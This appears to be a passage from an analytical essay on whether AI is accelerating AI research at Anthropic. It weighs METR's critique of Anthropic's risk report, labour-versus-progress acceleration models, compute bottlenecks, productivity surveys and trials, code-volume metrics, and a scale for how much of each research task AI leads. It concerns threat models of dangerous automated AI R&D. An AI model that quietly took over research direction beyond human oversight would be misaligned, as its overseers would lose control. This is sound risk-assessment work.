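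One of the five did not directly answer the question a second time. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question at first, and counted the missing answer as a no. METR said the accurate result was that fifteen people put the chance below 50 per cent and one did not directly answer.

METR considered 16 respondents a small sample. It also doubted that staff could judge the matter well, because its own randomised trials had made it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work. Forecasting what a new model could do with better tools is even harder than making those estimates.

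METR classed the survey's small sample, wording and follow-up as minor issues, and the coarse answers and doubts about people's judgement as significant ones. The significant issues are also the hardest to fix, because a larger survey with neutral wording would still have had both.

Even so, METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI R&D. In the summary it published on 8 May, METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk if it had had to rely on the original report alone. It was persuaded partly by its own tests, which included estimates of how long a software task the model could complete. The public had also been using Opus 4.6 for months, and there were no credible reports that it had substantially automated any of the scientific fields that worried METR.

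The second piece of evidence has a weakness, since a company that had automated its research might not disclose it. But Opus 4.6 was available to a great many researchers, including academics with strong reasons to publish such a result. Anthropic could also have vetoed METR's review, but it made no redactions and allowed METR to publish the criticisms.

METR's agreement matters here because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's survey. In February 2026, a company could have AI write nearly all the code for most of its products while its best released model could not replace a junior researcher. That is strong evidence that the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much research AI has automated. But METR's agreement applies only to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and METR explicitly excluded Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model.

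METR also thought Anthropic had set itself too easy a question, because AI could greatly speed up research while people still chose its direction.

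## The case that research can speed up before AI leads it

METR agreed with Anthropic's risk report that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but rated itself "Uncertain" on whether that was enough to treat the risk from automated research as low for now. Its counterexample was an AI that did all the execution, including engineering, running experiments and analysing results, while people stayed in charge of the overall direction. METR thought AI progress could still speed up massively in that case, and bring the same dangers.

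On this third view, how fast the models improve matters more than who leads the research. So METR suggested that Anthropic track measures such as algorithmic efficiency (how little computing it takes to reach a given level of ability) and its spending on each research input.

Anthropic later made a similar claim in a June 2026 essay, writing that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, "a conservative reading of our evidence still implies compounding acceleration". People would mostly set direction, which Anthropic puts at a "single-digit fraction" of the work, and Claude would do the rest. Anthropic thought it was probably heading into this future, one of three described in the essay.

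Someone can hold this view and still agree with Lambert that the best researchers' intuition is hard to replace. But the view depends on the claim that the work people hand over to AI was what had been holding research back.

### What it means for labour to go faster

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, defines labour acceleration in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. An AI gives a company a labour acceleration of 5 if it is as useful for making more powerful AI as having all the employees work five times faster. In this comparison, the faster employees can use only AI systems that were public in January 2023. The company with the AI may spend as much on running it as on salaries.

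"Faster" here applies to everything employees do, including meetings, reading and thinking. An engineer who gets her code ten times sooner has a labour acceleration of 10 only if she does nothing but code.

Progress acceleration is how many times faster the models improve. Greenblatt warns that a labour acceleration of 5 won't necessarily make research five times faster, because research may also need compute, and speeding up labour doesn't add chips. He prefers to measure labour because it comes closer to describing the AI itself, whereas progress also depends on outside circumstances, such as how many chips the company owns.

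In a later Redwood Research article, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt also says that quadrupling a company's staff is much less useful than making the existing staff four times as fast. People working side by side duplicate each other's efforts, and some steps can't start until others have finished. So the Anthropic researcher who reportedly had 174 copies of Claude running experiments had a labour acceleration far below 174.

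A reader of Greenblatt's first post found a gap in the definition of labour acceleration. Companies now use models to produce training data and grade answers for other models, on a scale that no staff could match at any plausible speed. Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees would typically do. The reader pointed out that a model might then be mediocre at researchers' usual tasks but so good at mass-producing training exercises that progress sped up sharply anyway. The reader thought this unlikely in the short term. If this happened, labour acceleration would understate the model's effect.

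### Amdahl's law

The simplest way to get from faster coding to faster labour is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for what happens when only part of a process speeds up. If that part used to take a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, then:

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that coding takes 40 per cent of research time and AI makes it 10 times faster. In a project that used to take 100 days, the 40 days of coding now take 4, and the other work still takes 60. The project takes 64 days, a speed-up of about 1.56 times. If the code appeared instantly, the project would still take 60 days, a speed-up of about 1.67 times.

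| Share of the work AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI does that share 10 times faster | Speed-up if that share takes no time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

When AI speeds up only 40 per cent of the work, it hardly matters whether coding becomes 10 or 100 times faster. How many kinds of work AI can take on matters much more. In February 2026, Amodei estimated an overall speed-up of 15 to 20 per cent. By Amdahl's law, that could mean coding took 40 per cent of the time and became about 1.6 times faster, after counting the time spent prompting and checking Claude. It could also mean that about a sixth of the work became ten times faster, and we can't tell which from the estimate alone.

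The bottom row roughly matches METR's example if setting direction takes 5 per cent of the work, which is consistent with Anthropic's "single-digit fraction". Making labour seven times faster would be an enormous change, so METR was right that a dramatic speed-up is possible without full automation.

But Anthropic's word "compounding" needs qualifying, because the gains shrink if 5 per cent of the work still goes at human speed. Doubling Claude's speedup from 10 times to 20 would raise the overall figure from 6.9 to 10.3, and the next doubling would raise it only to 13.6. The overall figure could not pass 20. For labour to keep accelerating beyond that, AI would have to speed up the setting of direction too, and Anthropic and Lambert disagree about whether it can.

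Amdahl's law may also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that researchers need the same mix of coding and other work as before. When code takes little time to write, a researcher can test twenty versions of an idea instead of spending an afternoon working out which one is best. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, uses a more general formula that allows for this. If researchers can't change the mix at all, the formula gives the same answer as Amdahl's law. In a middle case, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, the speed-up is s to the power of p, which has no ceiling. In the 40 per cent example, that is 10 to the power of 0.4, or about 2.5.

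The true figure for a typical research project is probably between 1.56 and 2.5. Testing twenty versions also takes far more computing than testing one, which neither estimate accounts for.

### Code review at Anthropic

Anthropic has already seen Amdahl's law at work. As Claude wrote more code, human review became a new bottleneck, because Claude's speed doesn't help engineers read faster.

Suppose 30 of the 40 coding days in the example went on writing code and 10 on reviewing it. If only the writing becomes 10 times faster, the project takes 73 days instead of 64, and the speed-up falls from 1.56 to 1.37. If Claude also produces so much code that review takes 20 days, the project takes 83 days and the speed-up is only 1.2.

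Cherny said Claude also reviews every pull request. In Anthropic's test on past changes, its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The company's engineers had missed all of those bugs, so this is good evidence that Claude's review is worth adding to human review. It is weaker evidence that Claude could replace human reviewers, because the test did not include the bugs that people had caught. Anthropic would need to know how many of those Claude misses before it could safely drop human review.

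Anthropic expects people to stop writing code once Claude's code is as good as theirs, and to spend their time reviewing Claude's instead. If they can't keep up, review will limit the speed of AI development. The problem is probably worse for merged code than for experiments, because nobody has to maintain a script that runs once. But a researcher still has to notice if a bug in the script has produced a false result, and that may be harder in code they didn't write.

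### Adding compute

So far the arithmetic has covered only labour. A researcher who works four times as fast still has to wait for chips.

Economists model this with a production function, a formula that calculates output from the quantities of inputs. If labour (L) and compute (C) both start at 1 and have equal weight, the Cobb-Douglas production function gives output as the square root of L times the square root of C. Quadrupling labour with the same compute then doubles output.

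That result depends on how easily labour can stand in for compute. The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution, written σ. Suppose labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute. The elasticity is the percentage by which a company that keeps its costs down will then raise its ratio of compute to labour. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes. If it is below 1, they are complements, like bicycle frames and wheels, and a surplus of one is of little use without the other. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ is exactly 1. The general formula, known as CES for "constant elasticity of substitution", is:

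output = (0.5 × L^ρ + 0.5 × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1. If compute stays at 1, the formula simplifies to 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/L), which is Amdahl's law with p = 0.5. Four times the labour gives 1.6 times the output, and no amount of labour can more than double output.

| Labour, with compute fixed | Output if σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | Output if σ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 times | 2 | 1.6 |
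| 10 times | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 2 |

The two columns are fairly close for the modest accelerations people were discussing in 2026, but very far apart for the large ones that would follow if AI did nearly all the work. So even if compute hasn't held research back much yet, it could do so later.

Equal weights are only a convenience. In his later article, Greenblatt guesses that Cobb-Douglas is roughly right, with a weight of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute for experiments. He gets from labour acceleration to progress acceleration like this:

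1. Suppose AI makes labour four times as fast.
2. Four to the power of 0.55 is about 2.15, so research on better algorithms goes 2.15 times faster.
3. About two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms. The other third comes from using more compute in training, which faster staff don't speed up.
4. Two-thirds of 2.15, plus one-third, is about 1.75. The models therefore improve 1.75 times as fast.

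Greenblatt is unsure of the weights and finds a labour weight anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. With the same fourfold labour acceleration, the models would improve about 1.3 times as fast at the low end of that range and 2.1 times as fast at the high end. A claim that staff are four times as productive is therefore much weaker evidence of faster AI progress than it seems.

These calculations hold compute fixed to isolate what AI contributes, but companies keep buying chips. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which on Greenblatt's weights would multiply the total input to research by about 1.6 each year even if AI gave no help. Some of the extra input goes on offsetting the growing difficulty of finding improvements. An observed speed-up needn't all be due to AI. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*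 (2026) found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before, and some of that increase could have come from additional compute.

### Anthropic's estimate of what a doubling would take

How much extra labour speeds up progress matters because Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic acceleration is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. When Anthropic released the system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its staff were reporting a productivity gain of about four times. Anthropic estimated that reaching the threshold through higher staff productivity would take a gain "roughly an order of magnitude larger", or about 40 times.

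Redwood Research published Greenblatt's objection that this figure is far too high. By his numbers, a labour acceleration of a little over 5 would be enough. He thinks the required acceleration would be about 8 under a model by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. If either figure is right, Anthropic could cross its threshold much sooner than it expects.

Anthropic hasn't published the model behind its estimate. One could defend a figure as high as 40 by saying that labour and compute are complements. If σ were 0.5, with Greenblatt's weights, labour alone could never make research on algorithms more than about 2.2 times faster, or overall progress more than about 1.8 times faster, so no labour acceleration would reach the threshold. Some value of σ between 0.5 and 1 would give 40.

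Greenblatt suggests another explanation, that the fourfold gain in Anthropic's survey mostly captured "vibes" and didn't correspond to any precise kind of acceleration. A tenfold increase in the survey result would then not mean a labour acceleration of 40. But the estimate would also be of little use to outsiders trying to work out how close Anthropic is to the threshold.

### Whether labour can replace compute

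People who expect compute to slow research argue that ideas eventually have to be tested, and that tests need chips no matter how clever the researcher is. Others reply that good thinking can reduce the number of experiments needed, because researchers can design tests more carefully and use small runs to drop weak ideas before they try large runs.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies' behaviour. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so if compute can easily replace labour, companies should have started using much more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu collected figures on staff, wages, chip prices and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Because some of the companies are young, they had only 27 observations, each covering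 one company in one year.

They estimated the elasticity in two ways. When they treated compute as the input, they got 2.58, which would make labour and compute easy substitutes. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, they got −0.10. An elasticity below zero is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more of these large experiments.

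The answers differ because the largest models grew so quickly. Each unit of computing became cheaper, but experiments close to full size became more expensive, and their price rose faster than wages. For example, a researcher might want to know whether training on more worked math problems improves a model. If a small model can settle the question, the researcher can run more such tests as computing gets cheaper. But if the effect shows up only in models near full size, the same test gets more expensive with every generation.

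Neither number deserves much confidence. Companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This implies that the number of near-full-size experiments a company could run never changed, although the second analysis uses that number as an input. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. The first estimate uses better data, but it doesn't account for the possibility that larger models need larger experiments, which is the main reason to worry about compute.

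*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, describes the 2025 findings as inconclusive. It suggests that the best evidence would come from an AI company that gave its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compared their progress. That would be expensive, so a company could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they expected little from more researchers alone but a lot from doubling both, that would suggest that researchers and compute are complements.

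*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) models the different tasks in research as complements, but it doesn't help here because it leaves limits on experimental compute to future work.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also call the evidence on compute "mixed". They think the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at a much larger scale. But they can already make some predictions about large models from very small ones, and further research might improve the method. More efficient algorithms don't solve the problem by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs by the same proportion. If a company uses the freed compute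 to train a bigger model, it can run no more near-full-size experiments than before.

Chan and colleagues also suggest that AI might find improvements that need little or no compute to test. Time is another obstacle, because a full training run can take three months or more and extra labour does not make the chips run faster. However, a company can keep improving an existing model while it waits.

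Chan and colleagues illustrate why more AI labour could matter so much by asking readers to imagine a company whose researchers were ten times fewer or slower. They say AI progress would probably slow dramatically. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that ten times more labour would speed progress up dramatically. With equal weights on labour and compute, cutting labour to a tenth would cut output to about 32 per cent of its original level under Cobb-Douglas and to about 18 per cent if σ were 0.5. When labour and compute are stronger complements, losing researchers slows progress more, but adding them speeds it up less.

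### Choosing which experiments get the chips

Choosing experiments well matters more when code is easy to produce. Anthropic notes that an experiment now takes hardly any of people's time but still uses compute, so the question becomes "Which of these experiments is worth running?"

The choice of experiments can matter a lot. Suppose a team has enough chips to run 10 experiments a week, and one idea in eight is a real improvement. When the researchers wrote their own code, they could prepare only 8 experiments a week, so they ran them all. With Claude they can prepare 80.

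Before Claude, the team found one improvement a week. If it now picks 10 of the 80 experiments at random, it will find 1.25 a week on average, so making code ten times easier to produce has sped up its research by only a quarter. But 10 of the 80 ideas are good, and a team with the same code and chips that could pick them all out in advance would find 10 improvements a week.

The example explains how research taste can become more valuable as AI takes over the rest of the work, even though no real team can choose perfectly and good ideas aren't all equally valuable. When the team could run every experiment it prepared, a researcher who was good at choosing experiments had less chance to use that skill. Better judgement also lets labour replace compute, since correctly rejecting an experiment saves the compute it would have used.

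In METR's example, people keep control of the research direction, but this may take more of their time as AI speeds up everything else, because judging 80 proposals takes longer than judging 8. If they hurry, they may make worse choices. They could ask Claude to narrow the list, but then Claude would be making some of the research decisions.

Claude also uses compute to write code and analyse results, which leaves less for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. They think running AI models still accounts for a small part of what companies spend on research, but they found no published data on how much.

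## How much extra work the code represents

Estimating labour acceleration requires knowing how much more Anthropic's staff get done with Claude, and Claude's share of the code doesn't measure that. If an engineer has Claude write exactly the code she would have written herself, Claude's share is 100 per cent but no extra work gets done. Anthropic has published two figures that come closer: an eightfold rise in merged code per engineer, and a staff estimate of about four times the output. Most outside evidence suggests a smaller increase, perhaps to one and a half to two times as much useful work by the spring of 2026, though the people in those studies didn't have Anthropic's best model.

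### What the percentages count

Anthropic explains in a footnote to its June essay why its numbers differ. Its leaders' public estimate of 90 per cent or more includes scripts and experimental code. The measured figure of more than 80 per cent covers only lines merged to production, the code the company runs. Krieger's "effectively 100%" applied to most products, not to all of the company's code.

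Anthropic also gives two reasons why the 80 per cent may be too low. Its attribution system misses some of the lines Claude wrote. And people didn't write all the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude, because other programs generated some of them automatically.

Some invented numbers show how far apart honest answers can be. Suppose a company merges 1,000 lines in a day:

| Who wrote the lines | Lines |
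| --- | --- |
| Claude, with correct attribution | 820 |
| Claude, but the system missed it | 50 |
| Other programs, automatically | 100 |
| People | 30 |

Under Anthropic's method, Claude's share would be 82 per cent. If the attribution were fixed and the automatic code ignored, its share would be 870 lines out of 900, or 97 per cent. If staff also ran 1,000 lines of throwaway scripts that day, and Claude wrote 980 of them, its share of all the code, including the automatic code, would be 1,850 lines out of 2,000, or about 93 per cent. If all 30 of the human lines went into one product, people typed none of the code for the other products.

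By any of these counts, Claude's share of the code rose a lot, because its measured share was in the low single digits, in percent, before Claude Code came out in February 2025. But that share could have risen without any increase in the total amount of code.

### Eight times as much code

The total did grow. Anthropic reports that the number of lines each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 and climbed faster in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. (The essay's introduction gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which can't be quite the same comparison, since output was already rising in 2025.)

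Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity rather than quality. It also says it doesn't reward people for lines of code, which removes one motive for padding. But the count can rise without deliberate padding. A model may write fifty lines where a person would have written twenty, or add tests and documentation that people would have skipped. New lines may also replace old ones. In the month Cherny described, Claude removed almost as many lines as it added.

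Such counts are weak evidence of how much work gets done, as a figure in another of the essay's footnotes shows. Programmers made about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub in 2025. By mid-2026 the site was receiving 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year, but the world's programmers were probably not getting fourteen times as much done.

The eightfold figure is also hard to reconcile with the 80 per cent figure. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of eight times the 2024 volume, the other 20 per cent would be 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers have mostly stopped typing code, so they are not typing more of it than they did then. Either Claude's share was well above 80 per cent, or much of the remainder was automatic code and unattributed lines by Claude, as the footnote about attribution implies. The comparison is rough because one figure describes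 the typical engineer and the other the whole company.

An increase in code also represents less extra work if the code's quality falls. Anthropic considers code good if it works and another engineer can understand it and build on it. As evidence on whether Claude's code works, the company reports that staff have corrected Claude or taken over from it less and less often over the past year, including on the hardest tasks. Its only evidence on whether engineers can understand the code and build on it is staff opinion. Many staff, though not all, think Claude's code was still worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Anthropic expects it to be better than theirs within a year.

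If those staff are right, some of the extra code from 2025 was of lower quality, and people or Claude may have had to clean it up later. Even if Claude's code was as good as human code by 2026, the amount of code wouldn't show how much extra work was done, because there could still be far more files than the job needed.

### Four times the output

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, as without any AI. The question was about the kinds of projects respondents would have worked on anyway. In the model's system card, Anthropic gives a geometric mean of about four and describes the spread of answers as wide.

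Anthropic thinks the true gain in March was "somewhat lower". It says that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question's subtleties, and that METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. It still finds the overall claim plausible, and believes a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

Anthropic's estimates already differed widely before the fourfold figure appeared, which is a reason for caution. When the company surveyed 16 of its staff about Claude Opus 4.6 a month or two earlier, the median answer was that it had doubled their productivity. That same February, Amodei put the overall speed-up at 15 to 20 per cent. Part of the difference must be because the employees were estimating their own output and Amodei the whole company's.

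In the Redwood Research article on the poll, Greenblatt puts his own guess for Anthropic's labour acceleration with Mythos Preview at about 1.55, and at 1.75 for research engineering alone. He has low confidence in both numbers, but he thinks Anthropic employees who have considered the question in detail would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

Greenblatt separates several things people might mean by a fourfold gain. These include labour acceleration and how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. The second can be much larger than the first, because people with AI choose work that AI makes quick.

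METR illustrates this with a hypothetical academic who spends a tenth of her working week getting an AI to build a website that would have taken her 30 times as long by hand, and the rest of the week working as before. Without AI, the same output would have taken 0.9 + (0.1 × 30) = 3.9 weeks, so she could truthfully report working almost four times as fast. But she would never have spent three weeks building a website, and her research is going hardly any faster.

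Anthropic's wording about projects people would have worked on "regardless" should exclude the website. METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys still think about their current tasks. It describes the March exercise as a "130-person slack poll", referring to the workplace chat program Slack.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders between February and April 2026 to see how much the wording of the question matters. It asked how much AI had increased their speed, and asked in three different ways how much AI had increased the value of their work. One version was how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording.

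If the same gap applied at Anthropic, four times the speed would mean roughly 1.9 to 2.7 times the value. This rough conversion could easily be too low, because Anthropic's staff had a stronger model and the question Anthropic asked them may already have removed some of the gap.

It could also be too high, because METR's figures are self-reports as well. METR examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two had published work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees, who knew its earlier findings about overconfidence, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The sample was also far from random, because only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part.

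METR recommends that AI companies ask about value, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work. This would take Anthropic very little effort.

### Work nobody would otherwise have done

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They said they used Claude in 59 per cent of their work and that it made them 50 per cent more productive. They also estimated that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it. Together, these estimates suggest that about a sixth of all their work (27 per cent of 59 per cent) was new. The new work included nice-to-have dashboards, tedious documentation, and small repairs that people had been putting off.

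These numbers are less precise than they look. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire behind the study, offered brackets 20 points wide. The lowest option for work that wouldn't have happened was "0-20%", so if Anthropic averaged the midpoints, someone who thought the answer was zero would have counted as 10 per cent. The top option for productivity was more than 100 per cent, so someone who had doubled their output would have given nearly the same answer as someone who had increased it tenfold.

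In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API (the connection through which customers' programs use Claude) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have given an engineer four years to do it, so the fixes can't be counted as four years of labour saved. They made the API more reliable, which is clearly valuable to customers but does little to make the next model more capable.

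But some of the new work was exploration that would have taken too much effort to do by hand, and that may be where the best research results come from. One researcher in the study described running many copies of Claude at once on different approaches to a problem, and compared it to having "a million horses" instead of a faster car. If one of those approaches works, it could be worth much more than the hours it saved. Neither the lines of code nor the survey answers can show how often that happened.

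### METR's randomised trials

In early 2025, METR tried to measure AI's effect on productivity directly instead of relying on people's own estimates. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, had them list tasks they planned to do, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks with AI took 19 per cent longer. The developers believed AI had made them faster, and their estimates were about 40 percentage points too favourable.

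The slowdown result is out of date, because those developers used AI tools from before most programmers had coding agents. The gap between how much they thought the tools helped and the measured effect remains more relevant. Anthropic cites that gap as a reason to discount its own poll, and nobody has shown that better tools make people better at judging how much the tools help.

For the follow-up, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) recruited 47 new developers and 10 from the first trial. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new ones took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long either group took.

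METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back certain tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others from joining. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

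METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but says its data is "only very weak evidence" of how much more. The data is even weaker evidence about Anthropic, because an engineer like Cherny, who hadn't written code by hand for months, is the sort of person who would have turned the trial down. So the modest results from the follow-up don't support a large gain at Anthropic, but they give little reason to reject one.

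### A company that set out to double its output

A better comparison is a company where AI's share of the code rose almost as high as at Anthropic. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized firm that sells customer-support software. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the company attributed about 90 per cent of its pull requests to AI, up from almost none.

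The number of pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To find out how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, relative to coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. By this comparison, output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more, reaching 1.46 times its starting level by April 2026.

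The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, and He and colleagues can't tell how much of it AI caused. Better models could have contributed, but so could something unrelated to AI. They therefore estimate that AI multiplied the firm's output by between about 1.5 and 2.09.

People don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, although a public target gives them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

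Quality is harder to judge. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, which is mildly reassuring. But each reviewer was handling twice as many pull requests, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 per cent, so some faults may have gone unnoticed. The firm's monthly spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times.

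For Anthropic, this is good evidence that AI can write nearly all of a company's code while the company produces about twice as much, not ten times as much. It also makes the eightfold rise in lines look unusual, because He and colleagues estimate that AI use at the firm raised the number of lines changed per developer by a factor of about 2.2.

Anthropic's gain may well be larger. At the software firm, AI raised output by 44 per cent in codebases created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero. Anthropic started in 2021 and has little old code. Over the nine months after they started using AI, the firm's heaviest users produced roughly three times as much as in the month before, although productive people may simply use AI more. Anthropic's staff are heavy users, and they had Mythos Preview.

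On the other hand, the firm was a favourable case. It put no limit on what developers could spend on AI, and He and colleagues suggest treating their results as an upper bound for the industry. Customer-support software also has little in common with training code. A count of pull requests would leave out most of what a researcher does, including running experiments and interpreting the results.

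### From lines of code to finished software

A pull request is still only a step towards something people can use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tried to measure how much of the extra code gets that far. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, and matched each developer who took up an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They looked at tools that complete a line as the developer types, agents such as Claude Code that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. For developers who had adopted all of these, activity rose as follows:

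| Measure of activity | Compared with no AI tools |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A release is a numbered version of a program that developers package for people to use. Seventeen times as much code came with only 30 per cent more releases.

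The results for agents that work alongside the developer are the closest match to Anthropic. These agents multiplied lines of code by about 8.4 (a rise of 741 per cent), close to Anthropic's eightfold rise. Pull requests rose by 65 per cent and releases by 20 per cent. Anthropic's own December 2025 study found that merged pull requests per engineer rose by 67 per cent when its engineering teams adopted Claude Code. The two comparisons involve different periods and methods, so the match may be partly luck. Even so, an eightfold rise in lines is clearly compatible with a much smaller rise in finished work.

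Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to do later steps, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate from the pattern that the elasticity of substitution between what AI produces at one step and the human effort needed at the next is 0.25, which makes the two very strong complements. In the CES formula used earlier for labour and compute, with equal weights, unlimited AI output at one step would raise the output of the next by at most 26 per cent.

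They also looked at whether people used the extra software. New apps had become more common since mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces they checked, with little change in the fourth. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. MIT Sloan, in its September 2026 account of the work, notes that user reviews hadn't increased to match. Perhaps many of the new apps were poor, or people need more time to find the good ones.

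The comparison with Anthropic is weakest at this end. Demirer and colleagues say their data doesn't cover software that companies build for other businesses or only for themselves, and Anthropic's training code is the latter kind. Researchers don't have to package a script for an experiment or attract users to it. They only need it to produce a result. The gains from faster coding may therefore shrink less in research than they do between writing an app and publishing it in an app store. But someone still has to interpret the result and decide what to try next, so the extra code's value to AI research depends on how much of that work Claude can do.

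## How much of the research Claude leads

Deciding what to try next takes very little code, so counting code cannot show who does the research. A more direct method is to list the tasks that make up AI R&D and assess how much of each one AI does and who is in charge. An assessment of this kind, which Anthropic published in September 2026, found that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI R&D in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, the month of Krieger's talk.

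### A list of tasks

Epoch AI published its list of research tasks in June 2026 in response to a weakness it saw in forecasts of when AI will automate AI research. These forecasts usually extend a trend that is easy to measure, such as the growth of compute or the length of the software tasks a model can finish. Epoch AI argues that these trends leave out much of a researcher's job, such as keeping several projects going at once when nobody has defined success. With a list of tasks, a forecaster can at least see which parts of the job a rising benchmark score covers.

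The American government's O\*NET database was too coarse for this. The first task it gives for computer research scientists is analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which describes nearly everything they do. Epoch AI split a task in two whenever AI seemed likely to automate the parts at very different times. It also made finer divisions where a task calls for taste, because people disagree most about those. Its tasks fall into six categories:

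| Category | What it covers |
| --- | --- |
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training runs, tests of models, hardware, service to users |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployments, other people's work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, progress, decisions |

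Krieger's statement concerned part of one category, Build. Allotting compute belongs under Decide, and so does choosing which ideas to pursue.

Suppose ten experiments are waiting for chips, and there are only enough chips for four. The right-hand column illustrates what each level on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5 would mean for the person who has to choose which ones to run.

| Rating | AI's part | Dividing the chips |
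| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Not used | The research lead decides without AI |
| 1 | Marginal | A model polishes the memo announcing the decision |
| 2 | Assists | A model summarises earlier results, and the lead does the rest |
| 3 | Collaborates | A model costs every experiment and drafts several schedules, and the lead picks the four |
| 4 | Leads | The lead asks for a plan, and a model ranks the experiments and assigns the chips, subject to approval |
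| 5 | Autonomous | A model assigns chips as they become free, and nobody approves each choice |

The step from 3 to 4 is the one that matters for this task, because at 4 the model, not the person, chooses the experiments.

The same step is much harder to see in writing code. An AI that writes every line of a program can still be at level 3 if a person tells it what to build, makes the decisions along the way and fits the pieces together. Krieger's "effectively 100%" is therefore compatible with a rating of 3 for the task he was describing.

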